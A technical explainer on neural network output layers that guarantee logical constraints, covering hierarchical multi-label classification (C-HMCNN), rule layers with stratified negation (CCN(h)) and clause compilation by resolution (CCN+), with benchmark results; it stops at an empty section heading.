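# Neural network output layers that guarantee logical requirements

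## What is an output layer that guarantees a requirement?

A constraint layer is a final stage of a neural network that changes the network's raw outputs so that they always satisfy conditions specified in advance. These conditions can be logical or numerical. For example, a medical classifier that labels part of a scan "stomach" should also label it "gastrointestinal system", and the highest haemoglobin reading in a synthetic patient record should be no lower than the lowest one. An ordinary network learns such regularities from its training examples with varying success, and it can still break them on new inputs. Most work on constraint layers belongs to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with formal logic.

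### Scores, thresholds and clauses

*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a software package of constraint layers, gives the example of a network that looks at images from a self-driving car and decides which of four labels apply: traffic light, red, yellow and green. For each image, the network produces four scores, say between 0 and 1, which are its raw output. The programmer sets a threshold, often 0.5, and the system returns every label whose score is above it. Suppose the scores are 0.9 for traffic light, 0.7 for red, 0.1 for yellow and 0.6 for green. The system then reports a traffic light that is both red and green, because it checks each score against the threshold separately.

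Four requirements exclude such answers:

- not traffic light, or red, or yellow, or green
- not traffic light, or not red, or not yellow
- not traffic light, or not red, or not green
- not traffic light, or not yellow, or not green

Each line is a clause, which is a set of simple statements joined by "or", and at least one of them must be true. "Not" reverses a statement. A labelling has to satisfy all four lines, so an unwritten "and" joins them. Logicians call this conjunctive normal form, and any formula made of "and", "or" and "not" can be rewritten this way.

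The implication "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it can be written as "not A, or B". The survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) represents the knowledge that sharks are fish as an implication from shark to fish, which becomes the clause "not shark, or fish". In the same way, the top line of the traffic-light list means that a traffic light has at least one colour, and the lines below it mean that it never has two.

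Four yes-or-no labels allow 16 labellings. If the label "traffic light" is absent, every clause holds whatever the colours, so all 8 such labellings are valid, including odd ones such as red and green with no traffic light. If the label is present, exactly one colour must accompany it, which adds 3 valid labellings. These 11 labellings make up the feasible set, the set of all outputs that satisfy the requirements.

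### The guarantee

Write f(x, w) for the raw output that a network with weights w produces on input x, F for the feasible set, and L for the layer. The guarantee is then:

For every input x and every setting of the weights w, L(f(x, w)) ∈ F.

For a classifier, membership of F means that the labels read from the layer's scores form a valid labelling. The proof needs no knowledge of f, because if L maps every possible raw output to a member of F, it does so for any output this particular network produces. In *CASPER*, Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026) similarly define a model as compliant if, for every possible input, the values read from its output satisfy the requirements. They prove that adding their layer to any model makes the resulting model compliant.

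The guarantee holds for every input and every setting of the weights, including photographs unlike anything in the training set, inputs crafted by an attacker, and weights that haven't been trained yet. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) demonstrates the last case with a network that proposed accelerations for a drone and a layer that changed each proposal outside the permitted region. Roughly two thirds of the proposals were infeasible, but every acceleration the drone applied satisfied the constraint to numerical tolerance, even during training, before the network had learned to navigate.

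The formula assumes that F has at least one member. If the feasible set changes with the input, every input needs at least one permitted output. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, use an automatic solver to check this condition when they generate test problems, and discard requirements that fail. The guarantee covers only the written requirements, so labelling a green light "red" can be valid but wrong. *CAffNet* (2026), a paper on a layer for linear constraints, acknowledges this limit for its own method.

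Researchers build the guarantee in three ways. A layer can correct the output, for example by lowering the score for green below the threshold and leaving the score for red unchanged. It can give probability only to valid outputs, by setting the probabilities of the five forbidden labellings to zero and rescaling the other eleven to sum to one. Or the network can parametrise the feasible set, so that every output it can produce is valid. For example, it can output the lowest haemoglobin reading and a non-negative gap to the highest, instead of two separate readings.

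### Penalties, tests, proofs and monitors

There are other ways to keep a network within its requirements, and they differ in what one may conclude afterwards.

A soft penalty builds the requirements into training. In the version that *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) describes, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the total probability that the network gives to valid outputs. If the four traffic-light scores above are treated as independent probabilities, the eleven valid labellings together receive about 0.48, so the penalty is about 0.73. Training pushes the total towards 1 and the penalty towards 0, but they may not get there, and even a tiny penalty on the training images does not guarantee a valid output on a new one. A developer can only hope for fewer violations on average. The same paper points out that a soft penalty has an advantage when a requirement is wrong,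 because it merely biases the network, whereas a layer that gives probability only to permitted outputs makes the correct answer impossible.

Testing means running the network on many inputs and looking for violations. It can find faults and estimate the violation rate, which is the share of outputs that break at least one requirement. If 3,000 randomly chosen images produce no violations, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in a thousand, provided that future images come from the same source. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out a violation on an untested image.

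Verification takes a network and a property and returns either a mathematical proof that the property holds or a counterexample (Giunchiglia, 2022, *Deep Learning with Hard Logical Constraints*). For the inputs it covers, such a proof is as firm as the guarantee of a constraint layer. But it applies to one network with one setting of the weights, so retraining means proving everything again, and Giunchiglia notes that the techniques typically scale poorly. A constraint layer avoids both problems because its proof concerns only the layer, however large the network behind it. Verification can also address a narrower question. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) takes driving scenes on which a network meets its requirements and examines whether disturbing the input can make the network violate them.

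A monitor checks each output and blocks the invalid ones. If the check is correct, no invalid output gets through, whatever the input or weights, as with a constraint layer. But a constraint layer always returns a valid output, while a monitor that only rejects returns nothing when it blocks one. On the drone, such a monitor would have left the controller without a command for about two thirds of its proposals, and someone would still have had to decide what the drone should do in those cases.

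### How often networks break requirements

Such guarantees matter because networks don't always learn the requirements from their training data. The best-known measurement of this is in *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022), which added formal requirements to an existing collection of 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long. Boxes in the video frames mark the road users and traffic lights, and each box has some of 41 labels for who is there, what they are doing and where.

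The researchers wrote a set of requirements by hand, removed those that followed from the others, and then kept only those that the human annotations satisfied across the entire dataset. That left 243 clauses. Of these, 214 forbid a pair of labels from appearing together. Two others require at least one agent in every box and at least one location for every agent other than a traffic light. Most of the remaining 27 tie actions to agents, for example by requiring that whatever is crossing is a pedestrian or a cyclist. The list leaves out "Pedestrians should cross at crossings" because real pedestrians also cross elsewhere. It also leaves out the rule that nothing moves towards and away from the car at once. Some of the human annotations broke that rule by mistake, and the researchers dropped it instead of correcting the annotations.

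Together the clauses are severe. They admit 4,985,868 of the roughly 2.2 trillion possible labellings, or about one in 440,000.

Giunchiglia and colleagues then trained six video detectors in the ordinary way and varied the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. At the most favourable threshold, 0.1, more than 90% of the predictions broke at least one requirement, and at 0.9, 99% did. Greater accuracy did not reliably help, since one of the more accurate detectors broke more requirements than a less accurate one.

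Much of the 99% probably consists of boxes with too few labels rather than contradictory ones. Raising the threshold leaves fewer labels, and at a threshold of 1 none remain, so every prediction violates exactly the two clauses that require an agent and a location. But the detectors also made contradictory predictions. At a threshold of 0.5, each of the six labelled at least one traffic light both red and green. Their architectures date from 2017 to 2019, so the percentages don't directly measure how detectors perform in 2026.

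The researchers also used the dataset to test soft penalties, which add a term to the training loss that grows as the scores depart from the requirements. They tried three versions drawn from fuzzy logic (which lets statements be partly true) and three weights for the term. Accuracy often improved, but the number of predictions that violated the requirements never fell significantly. A constraint layer removes these violations by construction, and CCN+, a layer for general logical rules, did so while raising average accuracy.

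In their manifesto *Machine Learning with Requirements*, Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023) argue that developers should write down the requirements before collecting any data and let them shape every later stage, from data collection to deployment. If something goes wrong, developers should check the requirements first, then the data, then the model. They report a lowest violation rate of 89% on ROAD-R. They also give a medical example, in which a person's risk of developing diabetes within ten years cannot be smaller than the risk within five. They trained separate models for each horizon from one to ten years on data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The neural networks' predictions broke this rule at least once for over 99% of patients, compared with about 20% for logistic regression, a much simpler method.

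A requirement must be defined formally before it can be built into a constraint layer. "Not red, or not green" is precise enough, unlike "drive safely". Giunchiglia and colleagues stressed the importance of formal definitions when a journal reviewer objected that developers already look beyond accuracy, to qualities such as fairness and robustness, and asked what was new. This was part of their answer.

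The problem persists in more recent measurements, though its size depends heavily on the task. Konathala and colleagues had a standard image network, ResNet-18, draw a path across a picture of game terrain. A path is valid if it is connected, stays inside the grid and ends at the goal. Without the layer, the network produced invalid paths in 37.5% of cases on 12-by-12 grids and 93.6% on 30-by-30 grids. With the layer, it produced none on either. When they trained the network with the layer and then removed it, 90.6% of the paths on the large grid were invalid. When they added the layer only after ordinary training, none were. The guarantee therefore depends on having the layer in place when the network is used, not on training with it. Valid paths can still be poor ones, and only 12.1% of the paths on the large grid were also optimal routes across the terrain.

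The best evidence that a network can do without such a layer comes from Buleshnyi and colleagues. On their synthetic tasks with yes-or-no outputs, a sequential model learned the requirements from the data alone, with almost no violations and the best accuracy of the methods compared. Some violations in other experiments may therefore come from networks that decide each label separately, and a better architecture could remove many of them. It is less clear whether it would do so on unfamiliar inputs. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on networks that solve constraint problems, purely neural solvers still violate constraints when inputs differ from the training data, and extra computation at inference time does not fix this. A developer who can tolerate occasional violations may not need a constraint layer, but a low average violation rate is not enough if every output must meet the requirements.

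## How does a layer keep hierarchical labels consistent?

In hierarchical multi-label classification, an object can have several labels, and each label implies all the more general labels above it. For example, "stomach" implies "gastrointestinal system". A label can have more than one parent, but no chain of implications may lead back to the label it started from.

Many of the standard test problems come from biology. The Gene Ontology is a large shared vocabulary for what genes and proteins do, with terms ranging from general to specific. By definition, a protein with a specific term also has every more general term above it. Biologists call this the true path rule, and according to *Gene Ontology consistent protein function prediction*, prediction methods often neglect it. *Consistent probabilistic outputs for protein function prediction* (Obozinski, Lanckriet and colleagues, 2008) gives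 the example of a program that judges each term separately and assigns a protein "purine nucleotide binding" but not "nucleotide binding", a result that is hard to interpret.

### Two kinds of violation

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, distinguish two problems that can occur when a program reports the labels whose scores are above a threshold. A logical violation occurs when the program reports a child label without its parent. A hierarchy violation occurs when the child's score is higher than the parent's, even if the reported labels are consistent.

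For example, scores of 0.9 for "stomach" and 0.8 for "gastrointestinal system" are a hierarchy violation. At a threshold of 0.5, the program reports both labels, so there is no logical violation, but at 0.85 it reports only "stomach", which is a logical violation.

Preventing hierarchy violations also prevents logical violations at any threshold. If the parent's score is at least as high as the child's, the parent's score is above the threshold whenever the child's is. Researchers therefore usually require the stronger condition of no hierarchy violations, which lets the developer choose the threshold later.

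The argument assumes one threshold for all labels. With a threshold of 0.5 for "stomach" and 0.7 for "gastrointestinal system", scores of 0.6 for both would again violate the hierarchy. Xu, Ayyagari and colleagues (2026) tune a separate threshold for each class in *GHiML*, a paper on classifying seafloor photographs. They avoid the problem by never setting a parent's threshold higher than any of its descendants' thresholds.

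### Repairing the scores afterwards

Before 2020, most of the leading neural networks for this task could produce inconsistent scores, which a separate step repaired after training. If a child has a score of 0.3 and its parent has a score of 0.1, one repair takes the minimum and lowers the child to 0.1. Another takes the maximum and raises the parent to 0.3. Obozinski and colleagues introduced a third repair, a projection. The review *Hierarchical Ensemble Methods for Protein Function Prediction* describes it as finding the consistent scores with the smallest total squared distance from the original ones. In this example, it moves both scores to 0.2.

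All three repairs guarantee consistent labels, but they can give different answers. At a threshold of 0.25, the program reports both labels if it uses the maximum, and neither if it uses the minimum or the projection. The right answer depends on which of the two scores was wrong, and the network learned its scores without taking the repair into account.

### The maximum layer

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, made the maximum part of the network and trained the network through it. Their system, C-HMCNN, works with any network that produces one score per class. Write h_A for the raw score of class A, and D_A for the set that contains A and all its descendants. The output of the layer for A is:

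MCM_A = the largest h_B among all classes B in D_A

If the raw scores are 0.2 for "binding", 0.4 for "nucleotide binding" and 0.7 for "purine nucleotide binding", the layer outputs 0.7 for all three.

The proof that the layer cannot violate the hierarchy takes two lines:

- If B is a descendant of A, every member of D_B is also a member of D_A.
- The maximum over a set is never smaller than the maximum over part of it, so MCM_A ≥ MCM_B.

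The programmer prepares a square table with one row and one column per class. An entry is 1 if the column's class belongs to D_A for the row's class A, and 0 otherwise. The layer multiplies each row by the raw scores, entry by entry, and takes the largest result. It has no weights to learn. The table's size depends only on the number of classes, not on the number of levels in the hierarchy. For 4,000 classes, the table has 16 million entries.

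The layer can raise a score but never lower one, so a wrong label deep in the hierarchy can spread to all its ancestors.

### Why the loss has to change

These networks usually learn by minimising binary cross-entropy, which adds −ln(score) for every label that is true and −ln(1 − score) for every label that is false. Training calculates the gradient of this loss with respect to each raw score and adjusts the weights to move that score in the opposite direction, so a negative gradient pushes the score up.

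Computing the loss from the maximum layer's outputs can push a score in the wrong direction. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz show this with an example where only the parent label is true, the child's raw score is 0.3, and the parent's is 0.1. The layer outputs 0.3 for both, so the loss is −ln(1 − 0.3) − ln(0.3), and both terms depend on the child's raw score. The gradient of the loss with respect to that score is 1/0.7 − 1/0.3, or about −1.9, so training raises the child's score even though the child label is false. The gradient for the parent's raw score is 0 because that score has no effect on the output, so training leaves it unchanged.

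More ancestors make this worse. Suppose a false label has raw score s and n true ancestors, all with lower raw scores. The gradient for s is 1/(1 − s) − n/s, which is positive only if s is above n/(n + 1). Training therefore lowers the false label's score only when it is above 0.5 with one ancestor, or above about 0.91 with ten.

The modified loss prevents a true parent from taking credit for a false child. Let y_A be 1 if label A is true and 0 if it is false. The loss for class A is:

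loss_A = −y_A · ln(largest y_B · h_B among all B in D_A) − (1 − y_A) · ln(1 − MCM_A)

When A is true, multiplying by y_B removes every false descendant from the maximum. When A is false, the loss uses the layer's output as before. In the worked example, the parent's term becomes −ln(0.1) and the child's term remains −ln(1 − 0.3). The gradients are now about 1.4 for the child and −10 for the parent, so training correctly lowers the child's score and raises the parent's.

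In their 2021 paper, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz prove that this holds in general. For every example and class, the gradient of the modified loss with respect to the raw score is zero or positive if the label is false, and zero or negative if it is true. A false label's score can affect only the terms of false classes, because the factor y_B removes it from the terms of true classes, and the terms of false classes can only lower scores. A true label's score can affect only the terms of true classes, because a false class has no true descendants, and those terms can only raise scores. The proof therefore requires training labels that respect the hierarchy.

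The theorem concerns each score separately, but all the scores share the network's weights, so an update that improves one can still worsen another. The layer's guarantee of consistent labels doesn't depend on the loss.

### Delegation

The theorem allows a gradient of zero, so a true parent's raw score may get no upward push when one of its true descendants has a higher raw score. The network can then rely on the descendant's score for the parent's output, which Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz call delegation. Formally, the network delegates class A to a descendant B on a given input if the layer outputs h_B for A and h_B is greater than h_A.

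They illustrate it with two rectangles in a square, one smaller than the other. A point belongs to the child class if it lies in the small rectangle, and to the parent class if it lies in either. The training set has 2,500 random points, and the network has only four hidden neurons, so it can't represent complicated shapes.

If the small rectangle lies inside the large one, the parent class is a single rectangle and easy to learn directly. If the rectangles are apart, the parent class has two separate pieces, and it is easier to learn only the large rectangle and take the rest from the child. C-HMCNN used whichever method suited the layout. It took the parent's prediction from the child for none of the points in the small rectangle when that rectangle was inside the large one, for all of them when the rectangles were apart, and for 85% of them in one layout where the rectangles partly overlapped.

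For comparison, the researchers trained two ordinary networks, each with a fixed strategy. One learned the child and the parent separately and repaired the scores with the minimum. The other learned the child and "parent but not child", and took the maximum of the two as the parent's score. The researchers then moved the small rectangle into the large one in nine steps and trained each system ten times per step. C-HMCNN did well at every step. The network that learned the parent directly did poorly in the first three steps, where the rectangles were apart, and the network that learned "parent but not child" got worse from the sixth step on.

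By definition, the raw scores violate the hierarchy whenever a prediction is delegated, and the layer repairs the violation. Removing the layer after training would leave all of these violations in the output. In the layout with separate rectangles, they would affect every point in the small rectangle.

### Results on 20 benchmarks

In 2020, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz tested C-HMCNN on 20 datasets commonly used for this task. Sixteen concern gene functions, two contain medical images, one contains images of microalgae and one contains emails from Enron. The gene datasets are difficult because they have many classes and few examples. Those that use the Gene Ontology have between 3,570 and 4,166 classes and at most 1,700 training examples each.

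The researchers measured performance by the area under a precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of predicted labels that are correct, and recall is the share of true labels that the system finds. At each threshold, the researchers calculated both values from the pooled predictions for all classes. The area under the curve summarises performance across all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1.

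The researchers compared C-HMCNN with four other models. Clus-Ens is an ensemble of decision trees. HMC-LMLP, which combines several neural networks, comes from *Reduction strategies for hierarchical multi-label classification in protein function prediction* (Cerri, Barros and colleagues, 2016). HMCN-R and HMCN-F are neural networks that learn from each level of the hierarchy as well as from the whole. The code for HMCN-R and HMCN-F wasn't public, so the researchers copied their scores from the original paper.

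C-HMCNN had the best score on 17 of the 20 datasets. Its average rank was 1.25, compared with 1.90 for HMCN-F, the strongest rival. These are some of the scores:

| Dataset | Classes | C-HMCNN | HMCN-F | Clus-Ens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellcycle (genes, FunCat) | 499 | 0.255 | 0.252 | 0.227 |
| Seq (genes, FunCat) | 499 | 0.292 | 0.291 | 0.284 |
| Gasch2 (genes, Gene Ontology) | 4,128 | 0.414 | 0.465 | 0.395 |
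| Diatoms (microalgae) | 398 | 0.758 | 0.530 | 0.501 |
| Enron (emails) | 56 | 0.756 | 0.724 | 0.696 |
| Imclef07a (medical images) | 96 | 0.956 | 0.950 | 0.803 |

The number of wins overstates C-HMCNN's lead over HMCN-F. On the eight datasets labelled with FunCat, a smaller catalogue of gene functions, the margin was between 0.001 and 0.008, while the standard deviation of C-HMCNN's own scores between runs was as high as 0.0026. The overall difference was statistically significant (p of about 0.006), but the 20 results aren't independent, because the 16 gene datasets are eight collections, each labelled once with FunCat and once with the Gene Ontology. The lead over Clus-Ens is clearer, since C-HMCNN beat it on every dataset.

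How much of this comes from the layer, and how much from the loss? Both papers tried to separate the two on the FunCat datasets. The averages over the eight datasets are:

| System | 2020 paper | 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, scores repaired afterwards | 0.225 | 0.244 |
| Training through the layer with the ordinary loss | 0.237 | 0.242 |
| Training through the layer with the modified loss | 0.241 | 0.264 |

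The full system did best in both papers, but the source of its gain differed. In the 2020 paper, most of the gain came from training through the layer. In the 2021 paper, training through the layer with the ordinary loss did slightly worse on six of the eight datasets than repairing the scores afterwards, and the whole gain came from the modified loss.

Part of the explanation is that the 2020 paper's baseline repaired the scores with the minimum, while the 2021 paper's baseline applied the maximum layer after training. The caption in the 2021 paper also seems to be wrong, because it calls the figures validation scores, but those for the full system are identical to the test scores reported elsewhere in the paper. The 2021 comparison is still more informative about the loss, because all three systems use the same maximum. Its result is what one would expect from the wrong-way gradients.

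An artificial test in the 2020 paper also favored the modified loss. It used nine classes, each a rectangle, with one class above all the others and one below them. Over ten runs, training through the layer gave an average score of 0.938 with the ordinary loss and 0.974 with the modified one. The best run scored 0.990 with either loss, but the worst scored 0.871 with the ordinary loss and 0.964 with the modified one.

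### What later classifiers have done with the method

Researchers still use C-HMCNN in 2026, mostly as a standard component. *TLMCM Network for Medical Image Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification* (2023) uses its layer and loss for medical images. Functional genomics is one of the three applications of Stoian and colleagues' software package. Xu and colleagues call C-HMCNN the "predominant framework" for the task and put it at the end of every model in their main comparison on seafloor images. Their accuracy gains come from adding machine-written text descriptions to the images, so those gains are not evidence for or against the layer.

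*Restrictive Hierarchical Semantic Segmentation for Stratified Tooth Layer Detection* (2025) instead works from the top of the hierarchy down. Its network estimates the probability of a child label given its parent, and multiplies this by the parent's probability. If the parent's probability is 0.1 and the conditional probability is 0.3, the child's is 0.03. The product can't exceed the parent's probability, so this guarantees consistency just as taking the maximum does, but a wrongly low probability for a parent also lowers the probabilities of all its descendants. Xu and colleagues use another method for iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with exactly one species each. The network divides a total probability of 1 among 10,000 species, and each larger group receives the sum of its members' probabilities, which can't be less than any one of them.

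In *Hierarchy-Consistent Learning and Adaptive Loss Balancing for Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) build the features of parent classes from those of their children and report a lower violation rate than the models they compared it with. A maximum layer would reduce that rate to zero.

Later results on rare classes show that a perfectly consistent classifier can still be of little use. In *Improving Detection of Rare Nodes in Hierarchical Multi-Label Learning*, Xu, Gillis and colleagues (2026) reran C-HMCNN on the FunCat datasets and got nearly the same precision-recall scores as in 2020. But when they set a threshold of 0.5 and measured each class separately, average recall was between 0.34% and 4.26%, which means that the system missed nearly all the true labels of most classes. It could do so and remain consistent because an answer with no labels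 satisfies every hierarchy constraint. The measure used in 2020 hides this problem because, as Xu, Ayyagari and colleagues explain, it pools all classes, so the many easy cases in which a label is plainly absent dominate the score.

Xu, Gillis and colleagues kept the layer but reweighted the loss so that true labels counted more for rare classes and less for common ones. On the Derisi dataset, recall rose from 0.34% to 2.16%, while the pooled score hardly changed, from 19.58% to 19.61%. Recall also improved for the common classes, although the lower weight on their true labels should have made the network less likely to predict them. They suggest that the network learned these general classes indirectly, through their descendants, which would be large-scale delegation.

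## How can general rules between yes-or-no labels be enforced?

A hierarchy can only express that one label implies another, but many useful rules have several conditions or an exception. For example, if a medical image shows the abdomen but neither the middle nor the upper abdomen, then it shows the lower abdomen. In their 2021 paper, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz extended their hierarchy layer to such rules and called the result CCN(h). Here h is the underlying network, which can be any network that produces one score per label.

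### Rules with conditions and exceptions

Each rule has a body and a head. The body lists labels that must be present and labels that must be absent, and the head is the one label that must then be present:

A₁ and … and Aₖ and not Aₖ₊₁ and … and not Aₙ → A

CCN(h) turns such a rule into arithmetic. The score of "not A" is one minus the score of A. The score of a rule's body is the minimum of the scores of its conditions. The final score of a label is the maximum of its raw score and the scores of the bodies that imply it.

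Suppose the raw scores are 0.9 for "abdomen", 0.2 for "middle abdomen", 0.3 for "upper abdomen" and 0.4 for "lower abdomen". The body of the rule has a score of min(0.9, 0.8, 0.7) = 0.7, so the layer raises "lower abdomen" from 0.4 to 0.7. At a threshold of 0.5, the program now reports "lower abdomen".

The minimum of the conditions' scores is above the threshold exactly when every condition's score is. Multiplying the scores instead, as one would with independent probabilities, would not work. If two conditions each score 0.6, both are above the threshold of 0.5, but their product is 0.36, so the program could report both conditions and leave out the head.

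Using one minus a label's score as the score of its negation works only with a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, a label with a score of 0.6 is absent, but its negation scores 0.4, which is also below the threshold, so a rule that depends on the label's absence would have no effect. For any other threshold, the layer needs a formula for "not" that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 but leaves the threshold unchanged. The simplest has two straight segments that meet at the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, it turns 0.6 into about 0.74, which is above the threshold. The developer therefore has to fix the threshold before building the layer, whereas the maximum layer for hierarchies works with any threshold.

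Whoever writes a rule decides which outputs are valid and, by choosing the rule's head, also how the layer repairs a violation. Written as a clause, the abdomen rule is "not abdomen, or middle abdomen, or upper abdomen, or lower abdomen". If the network predicts only "abdomen", adding any of the other three labels would satisfy the clause, but CCN(h) adds "lower abdomen" because it is the rule's head.

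### Stratified negation

The head of one rule can appear in the body of another, so rules can form cycles. Suppose A implies B and B implies A, and their raw scores are 0.2 and 0.3. Any shared score of 0.3 or more satisfies both rules. CCN(h) takes the smallest, 0.3, which is too low for the program to report either label.

Circular rules are harder to enforce when the circle includes a "not". If "not A" implies B, "not B" implies A, and the network proposes neither label, then adding either A or B alone satisfies both rules, so there are two equally good corrections. The single rule "not A implies A" has no acceptable correction, because leaving A out breaks the rule, but once A is added, the rule no longer gives a reason for it.

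Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz therefore define precisely what a good correction is:

- It keeps every label that the network proposed.
- It satisfies all the rules.
- Every label it adds is the head of a rule whose body holds in the final answer.
- No smaller set of labels that keeps the network's proposals satisfies all the rules.

In the abdomen example, adding "upper abdomen" would be just as small a change as adding "lower abdomen", but no rule has "upper abdomen" as its head.

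Exactly one correction meets these conditions if the rules are stratified, which means that no label depends on its own negation, either directly or through other labels. To check this, one can draw an arrow from each label in a rule's body to the rule's head, and mark the arrow if the body negates the label. The rules are stratified if no circle of arrows contains a marked one. For example:

- car → vehicle
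- other vehicle → vehicle
- vehicle and not car → other vehicle

The arrows between "vehicle" and "other vehicle" form a circle, but neither is marked. The only marked arrow leads from "car" to "other vehicle", and no arrow leads back to "car", so these rules are stratified.

Stratification lets the layer sort the labels into levels, so that rules negate only labels from lower levels. Here "car" is on the first level, and the other two labels are on the second. No rule on the first level contains a "not", so adding a label never removes the reason for another one. The layer adds whatever labels the rules imply until nothing changes, and the order doesn't affect the result. These labels are then final, so "not car" is already either true or false when the layer reaches the second level, and the same argument applies there. Since each level has only one possible result, so does the whole procedure.

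Finding the corrected set of labels takes time proportional to the number of rules if the rules are stratified. Otherwise, finding a correction, or discovering that none exists, can take exponential time.

The linear time applies to finding the labels. To calculate the scores, the programmer first combines the rules on each level, so that "A and B imply C" and "C implies D" also give "A and B imply D". A graphics processor can then compute all the scores on one level in a single step, but there may be many more combined rules than original ones.

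### Training with rules

The ordinary loss can push scores in the wrong direction here, just as it can in a hierarchy. Suppose an image shows a car, and the raw scores are 0.6 for "vehicle", 0.2 for "car" and 0.3 for "other vehicle". The body "vehicle and not car" scores min(0.6, 0.8) = 0.6, so the layer raises "other vehicle" to 0.6, and the program reports the wrong kind of vehicle. Because the score for this false label now depends on the raw score for "vehicle", the loss gradient for "vehicle" is −1/0.6 + 1/0.4, or about 0.8. Training therefore lowers the "vehicle" score even though the image shows a vehicle.

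The real mistake is the low score for "car". When a label is false, the modified loss evaluates each rule that implies the label using only those of the rule's conditions that are false in the training labels. Here, the only such condition is "not car". The loss becomes −ln(0.6) − 2 ln(0.2), with gradients of about −1.7 for "vehicle" and −10 for "car", so training raises both scores. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz prove that the gradient for a label's raw score never has the wrong sign. As before, the training labels have to satisfy the rules.

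A network trained this way can use the rules to derive a label that is difficult to learn directly. The researchers tested this on the earlier two rectangles, with labels that followed the same pattern as "vehicle", "car" and "other vehicle". When the rectangles were apart, the network again derived the whole from its parts. When one rectangle was inside the other, the remainder had a hole in it and was hard to learn, so the network learned the whole and the inner rectangle and derived the remainder from them.

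### Results on 16 datasets

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz ran a test on 16 public datasets of real data: ten of text, and two each of music, images and genes. The datasets came without rules, so the researchers extracted some with the apriori algorithm, which searches for combinations of labels that regularly occur together. They obtained between 1 and 344 rules per dataset. Three datasets have a single rule, which requires one particular label when none of the others apply. The rules for two other datasets, Enron and Medical, contain practically no negation. The extracted rules describe regularities in the data, and an expert might not accept all of them as requirements.

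The researchers compared CCN(h) with four established methods, BR, ECC, RAKEL and CAMEL. They applied the same layer to the outputs of all four, so every system satisfied the rules and the comparison concerned only accuracy. CCN(h) had the best average rank on each of the six measures. Its lead over CAMEL was statistically significant on all but one-error, the share of examples in which the highest-scoring label is wrong.

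CCN(h) also uses a different underlying network from the competing methods, so the researchers trained the same network in two simpler ways. The table shows average precision, averaged over the 16 datasets. It measures how close the true labels are to the top when all labels are ranked by score, and a perfect result is 1.

| System | Average precision |
|---|---|
| CCN(h), trained through the layer with the modified loss | 0.728 |
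| Same network, trained through the layer with the ordinary loss | 0.726 |
| Same network, ordinary training, scores repaired afterwards | 0.725 |
| CAMEL, scores repaired afterwards | 0.714 |

More than three quarters of the lead over CAMEL therefore existed without using the rules in training. Compared with repairing the scores afterwards, the full system did better on 11 datasets, equally well on four and worse on one, but the average gain was only 0.003. The two did not differ significantly in multi-label accuracy, which measures the overlap between the reported and the true labels.

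The modified loss helped much more on the gene hierarchies. One likely reason is that the extracted rules affect few labels. On 12 of the 16 datasets, fewer than a quarter of the labels are the head of any rule, and the layer can change only those labels.

### From rules to arbitrary clauses

CCN(h) can only add labels. Every rule ends in a label that must be present, so an answer that contains all the labels satisfies any set of rules. Rules of this form therefore can't express "not traffic light, or not red, or not green", or any of the 214 clauses in ROAD-R that forbid two labels from appearing together.

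*CCN+* (Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) removed this restriction. It accepts requirements that combine labels with "and", "or" and "not" in any way (full propositional logic), as long as at least one labelling satisfies them all. The framework applies inference rules to the requirements, builds the result into the network's output layer, and adapts the loss to that layer.

With arbitrary clauses, a layer that corrects labels one at a time can reach a label for which no value satisfies every clause. Suppose one clause requires every shark to be a fish and another requires every fish to be an animal. The layer settles "shark" first, "animal" second and "fish" last, with raw scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. Neither clause links "shark" directly to "animal", so the layer leaves those two scores alone and reports a shark but no animal. The first clause then requires it to report "fish",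 and the second forbids it.

A one-time compilation step can prevent this using resolution, a standard inference rule that combines two clauses and removes a label they share. If one clause contains "fish" and another contains "not fish", at least one of the remaining parts must be true, because "fish" can't be both true and false. "Not shark, or fish" and "not fish, or animal" therefore give "not shark, or animal". With this extra clause, the layer raises "animal" to 0.9 before it gets to "fish".

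Compilation works as follows:

1. Choose a variable ordering, which is the order in which the layer will settle the labels.
2. Take the last label, and store all the clauses that mention it in a list for that label.
3. Combine each stored clause that contains the label with each stored clause that contains its negation. Add the results to the clauses that are left, but drop any result that contains both a label and its negation, since it is always true.
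4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the next label from the end, until every label has a list.

The clauses in each list mention only that label and earlier ones. To make a prediction, the layer goes through the labels from first to last and keeps each score between two bounds. "Not A" again scores one minus the final score of A. If a stored clause contains the current label, it sets a lower bound of one minus the highest score among its other parts. If it contains the label's negation, it sets an upper bound equal to the highest score among its other parts. Let x be the raw score, L the highest lower bound (0 if there is none) and U the lowest upper bound (1 if there is none). Then:

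final score = min(U, max(L, x))

At a threshold of 0.5, a label has no valid value only if one clause requires it to be true, another requires it to be false, and all the other parts of both clauses are false. But resolution has already combined those other parts into a clause about earlier labels, which the layer has already satisfied, so at least one of them is true. The argument fails only if resolution eventually produces an empty clause, which happens only if the requirements contradict one another.

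L can still be larger than U, for example when L = 0.4 and U = 0.1, but only when both are on the same side of 0.5, so the reported label is the same either way. The argument also assumes that no score is exactly 0.5, because a label and its negation would then have the same score.

### How the ordering affects the answer

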